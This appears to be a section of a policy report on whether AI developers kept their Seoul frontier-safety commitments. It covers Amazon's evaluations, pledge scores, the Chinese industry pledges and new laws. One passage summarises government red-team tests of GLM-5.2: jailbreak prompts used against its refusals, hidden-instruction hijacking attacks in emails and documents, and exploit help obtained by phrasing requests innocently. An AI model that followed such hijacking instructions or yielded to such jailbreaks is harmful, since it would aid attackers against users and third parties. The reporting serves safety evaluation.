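The next table lists the evidence for each promise that an outsider could check. "Shown" means the company has published evidence of keeping the promise, and "contradicted" means published evidence conflicts with the promise. "Not visible" means the company published a relevant report that lacks this evidence. "Unchecked" means the question is open, and is not a judgment of what the company did.

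| Company | Promise | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Publish information on safety evaluations at launch | Shown for two models, though one full report came late; unchecked for Nova 2 Pro and Ergo | Reports of July 2025 and January 2026 |
| Amazon | Look for the limits of a model's abilities | Partly contradicted for Nova Premier | Filters were active in some tests |
| Amazon | Compare people with and without the model | Not visible for Nova Premier; shown for Nova 2.0 Lite | Graded answers, then an uplift study |
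| Amazon | Test whether added safeguards work | Not visible | No published test of the new radiological filters |
| Amazon | Revisit the framework every year | Unchecked | First review was due in February 2026 |
| G42 | Publish a yearly transparency report | Shown for 2025; coverage of frontier models unchecked | Report of October 2025 |
| G42 | Have an outside review every year | Unchecked | – |
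| G42 | Set up governance, then expand red-teaming | Unchecked | Both deadlines have passed |
| Naver (2024 version) | Evaluate frontier systems every three months | Unchecked | Naver may not have classed any model as frontier AI |
| Naver (2026 version) | Report regularly on safety work and warn users about misleading AI content | Unchecked | In force only since July 2026 |
| Cohere | Publish evaluation results and limitations | Unchecked | – |
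| Cohere | Use independent testers before major releases | Unchecked | – |
| Magic | Develop its tests before deploying frontier coding models | Unchecked | May not yet be due |
| NVIDIA | Put data from risk evaluations in model cards | Unchecked | – |

The table omits Amazon's promise not to deploy a dangerous model because Amazon says no Nova model it tested crossed a threshold. The framework has led Amazon to run tests and add filters, but has not yet required it to cancel or delay a product. Tests and filters cost far less than a cancelled launch, so a company could do both faithfully and still abandon the framework when following it became expensive.

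Amazon calls its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* a "living document", but its January 2026 report still cites the February 2025 version. The report came out less than a year after that version, so this does not break the promise of a yearly review.

Companies can do work that outsiders cannot see, as the Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation shows. METR wrote that Amazon had given it information on how long the model would be in internal use before release, but the public report does not include the figure. If METR had not mentioned this, nobody outside the two organisations would have known that Amazon had looked at the matter. Other companies may have done similar work and written nothing about it.

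Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this information. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help a thief, and the prompts that draw out weapons advice are dangerous to publish. Promises about internal decisions, such as the Chief Scientist's approval at Cohere, normally leave no public record either, so the lack of one is almost no evidence of whether the company kept its promise.

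A company that tests its models carefully but never says so has kept its Seoul promise to test but broken its promise to report. Outsiders can't tell it apart from a company that did nothing, a problem the reporting promise was supposed to prevent.

In its answers to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire for AI developers on the OECD's website, Amazon wrote that it evaluates Nova models against its thresholds and adds safeguards before deploying any model that reaches them. This general assurance repeats Amazon's own framework in the present tense and gives no results. The two evaluation reports are much better evidence because they contain dates, named reviewers and numbers, including some unfavorable ones.

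### An earlier pledge to the White House

Three of the six publishers had already made similar promises to the White House in 2023. Amazon signed in July, and Cohere and NVIDIA in September. The eight voluntary commitments, which the White House obtained from leading AI companies, covered matters such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had publicly done by the end of 2024.

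The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 items and gave each company one point for every item that its own public documents showed it had met. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed in about 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest. The vague wording of the commitments was a main source of disagreement. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count, so each company's score depended partly on what it chose to publish.

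The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%.

| Company | Overall score | Items met, out of 30 | Items met on protecting model weights, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 66.7% | 20 | 1 |
| NVIDIA | 50.0% | 15 | 0 |
| Cohere | 43.4% | 13 | 0 |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but their findings for individual companies support the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero, three met two of the three items, and the remaining two, Amazon and Google, can have met only one each, which gives an average of 16.7%. Security is the area where a careful company has most reason to disclose little, so this score is a poor guide to how well companies guard their models.

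Some points were easy to earn. All three companies in the table received full marks on the four watermarking items, out of 30 items in total, and many signatories earned those marks because they made no image or audio models. Every company met the item on reporting what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red-teaming that covered all the risks named in the pledge, and only they shared non-public information with the government under a formal agreement.

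The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon joined in May 2024, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in the second.

The study cannot show whether joining the forum or pledging early makes a company behave better. Every company in it had signed the pledge, so there are no non-signatories for comparison, and there are no scores from before the pledge. The forum's members are also among the richest and most closely watched AI developers. They can afford safety teams and people to write up the results, and they would probably have scored well without joining anything. The White House also approached several of them first because they were already the leaders. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' existing business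 practices were a better match for the commitments.

Part of the correlation also comes from the scoring, because companies could earn one of the 30 points by belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Seven companies earned that point, largely through membership of the Frontier Model Forum. One point is too little to explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

The forum may still have helped, since Amazon drew on its technical advice. But IBM, which is not a member, scored 53.3% on the White House pledge, above NVIDIA and Cohere, and after Seoul it published only a summary of its existing governance. A company's score on the pledge was therefore a weak predictor of whether it would later write a full framework.

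The scores stop at the end of 2024, before Amazon, Cohere and NVIDIA published their frameworks, so they are only a baseline for judging later conduct. Amazon could not then show red-teaming across all the risks named in the White House pledge. Within seven months it had published weapons and cyber tests of Nova Premier, including unfavorable results. The timing suggests that the framework changed at least what Amazon disclosed, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single company, whose model was also newly capable.

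Companies' later conduct will be even harder to attribute to the Seoul commitments, because some of the same duties are becoming law. METR's December 2025 comparison already refers to the EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier AI. A company that publishes a safety evaluation in 2026 may be keeping a voluntary promise, preparing for regulation, or both.

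## Zhipu AI and the other signatories that published no framework

Eight of the smaller signatories never published a full safety framework: Zhipu AI, Mistral AI, MiniMax, 01.AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Inflection AI, IBM and Samsung. (IBM and Samsung released related documents that METR does not count.) Without published thresholds or test schedules to check these companies against, outsiders have to rely on surveys, independent tests and legally required disclosures. Most of the eight have very little such evidence available. Zhipu has the fullest record, and its models are among the most capable from any smaller signatory.

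Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in Beijing in 2019. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its stock market value in July 2026 at about $65 billion. Amazon's framework is eight pages long, so cost can't explain why Zhipu still has none.

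### Zhipu's two sets of survey answers

The Future of Life Institute sends a questionnaire to the companies it grades in its safety index. Zhipu answered in 2025 and again in 2026, when four of the nine companies (xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not reply.

| Question | Zhipu's answer in 2025 | Zhipu's answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have a safety framework? | Published, with implementation in progress | None published yet |
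| Who works on technical safety? | Confidential | A "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff |
| Must it tell the authorities if a model proves unacceptably dangerous? | Yes, the regulator | Yes, the regulator |
| Does it have a plan for keeping human-level AI under control? | Yes, but unpublished, because its models are not at that level | Yes, but unpublished, because the field is too uncertain |
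| How many of five listed emergency measures are in place? | Four | Five |

The two answers about the framework contradict each other. The 2026 answer is the credible one, because METR's list still included no document from Zhipu in December 2025. The 2025 answer probably explains why the Future of Life Institute credited Zhipu with publishing a framework in November 2025. Zhipu may have been counting an internal policy or a Chinese industry pledge it signed in December 2024, but this is a guess.

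The mistake is a reason to be cautious about the other answers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official statements are true.

The question about notifying the regulator concerned models that exceed the "unacceptable-risk" threshold in the company's own safety framework. Zhipu has published no such threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what would trigger the notification.

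In 2025 the institute also asked whether companies retrain a copy of a model to excel at dangerous tasks before they release the original. Testing the retrained copy shows what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Zhipu said it had done so for biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and politics. OpenAI and xAI said they had not done it at all, and OpenAI explained that it does not release the weights of the models in question. The test is especially useful for a company like Zhipu that releases open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it the same way.

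Zhipu's results do not seem to be public. The reviewers for the 2026 index gave the company an F for risk assessment, placing it among companies that offered "little to no substance to assess". Zhipu also said in 2026 that it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its most capable public model for dangerous abilities before release.

Zhipu's strongest answers were on emergencies. By 2026 it said it could return every user to an earlier version of a model within 12 hours and quickly restrict what a model does. It also reported a written response plan with a named commander, round-the-clock contacts with government agencies, and a live drill in the past year. Of these five measures, only the drill was missing in 2025. The measures suit a chatbot running on Zhipu's own servers, but Zhipu cannot roll back a model that people have already downloaded.

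### A D- without a framework

In the institute's July 2026 index, Zhipu came fifth of nine companies with a D-. It scored 0.88 on a scale where an A is 4.0, effectively tied with Alibaba Cloud at 0.87. The next table compares Zhipu with xAI, which has published a framework, and Mistral, which has not.

| Area | Zhipu | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | F | F |
| Risk assessment | F | D- | F |
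| Current harms | C- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |

Zhipu ranked above xAI because it scored higher on current harms, an area that covers safety benchmarks, privacy and real incidents. The reviewers gave xAI a failing grade in that area after reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors. xAI did slightly better than Zhipu on safety frameworks and risk assessment, the two areas closest to the Seoul commitments.

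A company with no framework could still get a D- for safety frameworks because the reviewers gave some credit for signing pledges, though one reviewer called the pledges "generic". Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud also received a little credit for having dedicated safety teams.

The reviewers concluded that Zhipu's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". They criticised its "complete passivity" in leaving the most extreme risks to the government. The institute uses the same wording for Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, so this is a verdict on Chinese companies in general. The regulatory environment can't fully explain Zhipu's rating, because DeepSeek works under the same national rules and scored only 0.47. About half of Zhipu's score must come from something else, such as its safety team, its benchmark results or its willingness to answer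 the survey.

Chinese regulation plausibly explains some of what Zhipu reports. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes rules, in force since August 2023, that require a company to register a generative AI model that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. A national standard from April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk and requires ways to respond quickly to emergencies. Separate guidelines, published in draft in December 2024 and finalized in September 2025, sort AI incidents into four levels of severity and recommend preparation, monitoring, response and review. Zhipu's emergency measures are close to what these documents require or recommend.

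But the Chinese rules mostly concern harmful content, discrimination and ordinary security failures. They do not require a company to define when a model would be too dangerous to release, which is the main Seoul commitment. Chinese authorities have begun to look at more serious dangers. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, reported on tests of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. It rated two high risk, and one of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code.

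Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No one in the corporate leadership of the other eight companies in the index signed it. Signing required little sacrifice from Zhipu, however, because the letter does not restrict any model the company sells today.

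### The Chinese industry's own pledge

By the Paris summit, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had all made a second set of promises. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) commits seventeen Chinese companies to setting up safety teams, testing their models, protecting data and infrastructure, being open about their models' limits, and doing safety research. The other signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. Of the seventeen, only Zhipu had already signed in Seoul.

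Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, concluded that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese ones directly, because the two texts are so similar and use identical language in places. Both commit companies to red-teaming, transparency about what models can and cannot do, and internal structures for managing risk. They differ most on thresholds and publication.

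| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Red-team models before each release or update |
| Thresholds | State when a severe risk becomes intolerable, with specific examples | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Halting | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the threshold | No equivalent |
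| Security | Protect unreleased model weights and guard against insiders | Encrypt business data, control access, look for poisoned training data and test infrastructure for weaknesses |
| Open-weight models | No specific provision | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Publication | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Disclose safety measures and models' limits, with no framework and no deadline |

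A company could therefore keep every Chinese commitment without writing the document it had promised in Seoul. Singer suggests that China left out red lines because its government wanted to encourage AI after a damaging crackdown on technology companies. The same motive could explain why no Chinese signatory has published a framework, but this is an inference, and none of the three companies appears to have given this reason.

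The Chinese pledge has one advantage over the Seoul commitments, which is that a company that ignores it risks annoying its regulator. A government ministry guides the industry alliance that organised the pledge, and Singer notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations formed a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The governments behind the Seoul commitments have no comparable power over a company in Beijing.

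In July 2025 CnAISDA, a newly formed network of Chinese research institutes, issued an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds a commitment to international cooperation and asks companies to assess how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields" and prevent abuse in high-risk situations. This is closer to the subject of the Seoul commitments, but the framework doesn't mention any weapons or set thresholds. CAICT, which led the work, said it would use disclosure and testing to help put the commitments into practice.

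In October, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled their commitments. A reader replied below the article that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed in July how they were carrying out the Chinese pledge. Both can be right, because a report on the Chinese pledge would be some evidence of safety work but not a framework with thresholds.

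### What outside tests found in GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at release. It was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and in cyberattack ability to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier.

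| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known flaws in Chrome's code engine | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Olympiad-level science problems | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
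| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models on science questions but was well behind on long practical tasks. Zhipu had advertised the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test, whose problems the model could not have seen in training.

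GLM-5.2 was more capable than any model that existed when Zhipu signed in 2024, although a strict reading of the Seoul definition of frontier AI might exclude a model months behind the leaders.

CAISI next tested GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse with 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and used whichever worked best. The model still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

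By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on the Chrome engine, with up to 300 messages each, when the request did not sound malicious. Security researchers do this kind of work legitimately, so a model that refused every such task would be of little use to them. But an attacker could get the same help by not mentioning a malicious purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured how fully the model complied, not whether its answers were correct, so the result shows a weaker safeguard but not how much the answers would help someone build a weapon.

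GLM-5.2 did best against agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for another person. CAISI hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than closed American ones. CAISI judged it potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against both hijacking and jailbreaks.

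CAISI compared GLM-5.2, running on CAISI's servers with no added filters, with American models that had the filters their ordinary users get. Zhipu's own service might therefore block more requests than GLM-5.2 did in these tests. But people who download GLM-5.2 get it without filters, so CAISI tested it as an attacker would probably use it.

Even the good results are limited, because people who download an open-weight model can alter it until it stops refusing. CAISI tried only prompts, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Resistance to hijacking is more durable than refusals because it protects the user, who has no reason to remove it, whereas a malicious user has good reason to remove refusals that protect other people.

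The most important safety decision for an open-weight model is whether to release the weights. A framework would show how Zhipu makes that decision. Amazon, for example, has set a threshold for help with cyberattacks. If Zhipu had a similar threshold, it would have had to explain why GLM-5.2 was below it. Zhipu published no results of its own on cyberattacks, hijacking or safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered the risks of releasing the weights.

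CAISI's tests suggest that Zhipu does safety work even though it has published no framework, because a model rarely refuses this consistently unless its developer trained it to. Zhipu may therefore have kept part of its Seoul promise to reduce risks. It has not kept its promises to publish a framework and state its thresholds. An outside laboratory supplied the safety results that Zhipu left out.

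### The other seven companies

METR's December 2025 list includes no framework from Mistral, MiniMax, 01.AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or Inflection AI, and no later one is known. None of the five appears to have explained why, so the reasons below are inferences.

**Mistral AI** still develops large models. The Future of Life Institute assessed its flagship, Mistral Large 3, and ranked the company last of nine with a score of 0.33. The reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and at times dismiss them, so the company may see little need for a framework. Mistral could also argue that its models trail the frontier. Its inclusion in the institute's 2026 index does not settle whether they do, because the institute selected companies partly to include at least one from Europe.

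**MiniMax** signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024 and the Seoul commitments two months later. It still trains its own large models and released the open-weight MiniMax-M2 in October 2025. Joining so late was a fair excuse for missing the Paris deadline, but not for publishing no framework since. Like Zhipu, MiniMax may regard Chinese regulation and the Chinese commitments as enough.

**01.AI** signed both pledges when MiniMax did, but it had already begun to withdraw from frontier model development. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in January 2025 that the company would stop training the largest models, and it has since concentrated on business products, partly built on DeepSeek's models. It probably has no frontier model to write a framework for. It is less clear why it joined a pledge about frontier models a month after giving up on building them.

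**The Technology Innovation Institute** belongs to Abu Dhabi's government research council. It still releases open Falcon models but has moved towards smaller ones. Its largest, from 2023, has 180 billion parameters, while the Falcon-H1 family of 2025 goes up to 34 billion. The institute may consider its current models too small to need a framework. A lack of local expertise doesn't convincingly explain why it has not published one, because its neighbour G42 found outside advisers to help write its own.

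**Inflection AI** had lost most of its staff before it signed the commitments. Microsoft hired two of its three founders and much of the team in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. This is most likely why Inflection never published the framework it had looked forward to discussing in France.

**IBM** has published only its February 2025 summary of existing governance. IBM says this governance already meets the main aims of the commitments. It still develops its Granite models, which are mostly small and meant for business use, and does not compete with the most capable general-purpose models. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

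**Samsung** has published only its framework for on-device AI. It develops its own Gauss models for its products and also uses models from other companies, such as Google. This probably explains why the framework is limited to devices such as phones and appliances. But Samsung signed a pledge about frontier AI, and its framework does not cover what it would do if it built a larger model.

Being behind the frontier is a reasonable defence for 01.AI and Inflection, and perhaps for the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung. It is weaker for Mistral and MiniMax, and weakest for Zhipu. Even the companies that had stopped competing at the frontier could have published a short document, as NVIDIA did despite having no frontier model.

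### Which laws now require a framework

Three laws now require some AI developers to manage severe risks and document how they do so. The laws differ in whom they cover and whether the public can see the documentation.

| Law | Date | Developers covered | Who sees the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Those offering general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
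| California's Senate Bill 53 | 1 January 2026 | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The public |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Those with systems trained on at least 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | The science ministry |

The EU's dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to write a "Safety and Security Framework" covering CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Those that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the same legal duties.

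California's law is closest to the Seoul promise because it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish frameworks. South Korea's law requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the government, but it does not require a public framework.

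These thresholds leave out many of the eight companies. Zhipu's revenue of $105 million is far below California's $500 million limit, though CAISI reports that its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that pace it would pass the limit in 2028. IBM and Samsung earn far more than the limit, but the duty would apply to them only if they also trained a large enough model. The EU's lower computing threshold could cover Zhipu, MiniMax and Mistral if they offer large enough models in Europe. The EU AI Act exempts open models from some of its rules, but not from the duties for models with systemic risk.

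So far, the laws seem to have produced new documents mainly from companies that already had a framework. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic, for example, now has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties in California and the EU, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. All five had already published a framework, or at least a draft, by the Paris summit.

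Mistral is the best test of whether a law can succeed where the Seoul commitments failed. It is based in the EU, and it signed the EU Code after breaking its promise to publish a framework. Mistral Large 3 came out in December 2025, after the Act's duties had taken effect, so the extra time the Act allows for older models does not apply. If Mistral used more than 10²⁵ operations to train Large 3, it should have written a framework and given it to the AI Office.

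The institute found no public framework from Mistral, but its evidence stops on 3 June 2026, two months before the EU could begin to enforce these rules. Mistral may have a private framework. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that companies give their frameworks and their reports on individual models to the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), they need to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

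So no public evidence shows that a law has made any company that broke its Seoul promise write a framework. Mistral may have given one to the AI Office, its models may fall below the threshold, or it may be breaking the rules. The AI Office has been able to demand information from Mistral since August 2026 and can find out which is true, but it does not have to tell the public.
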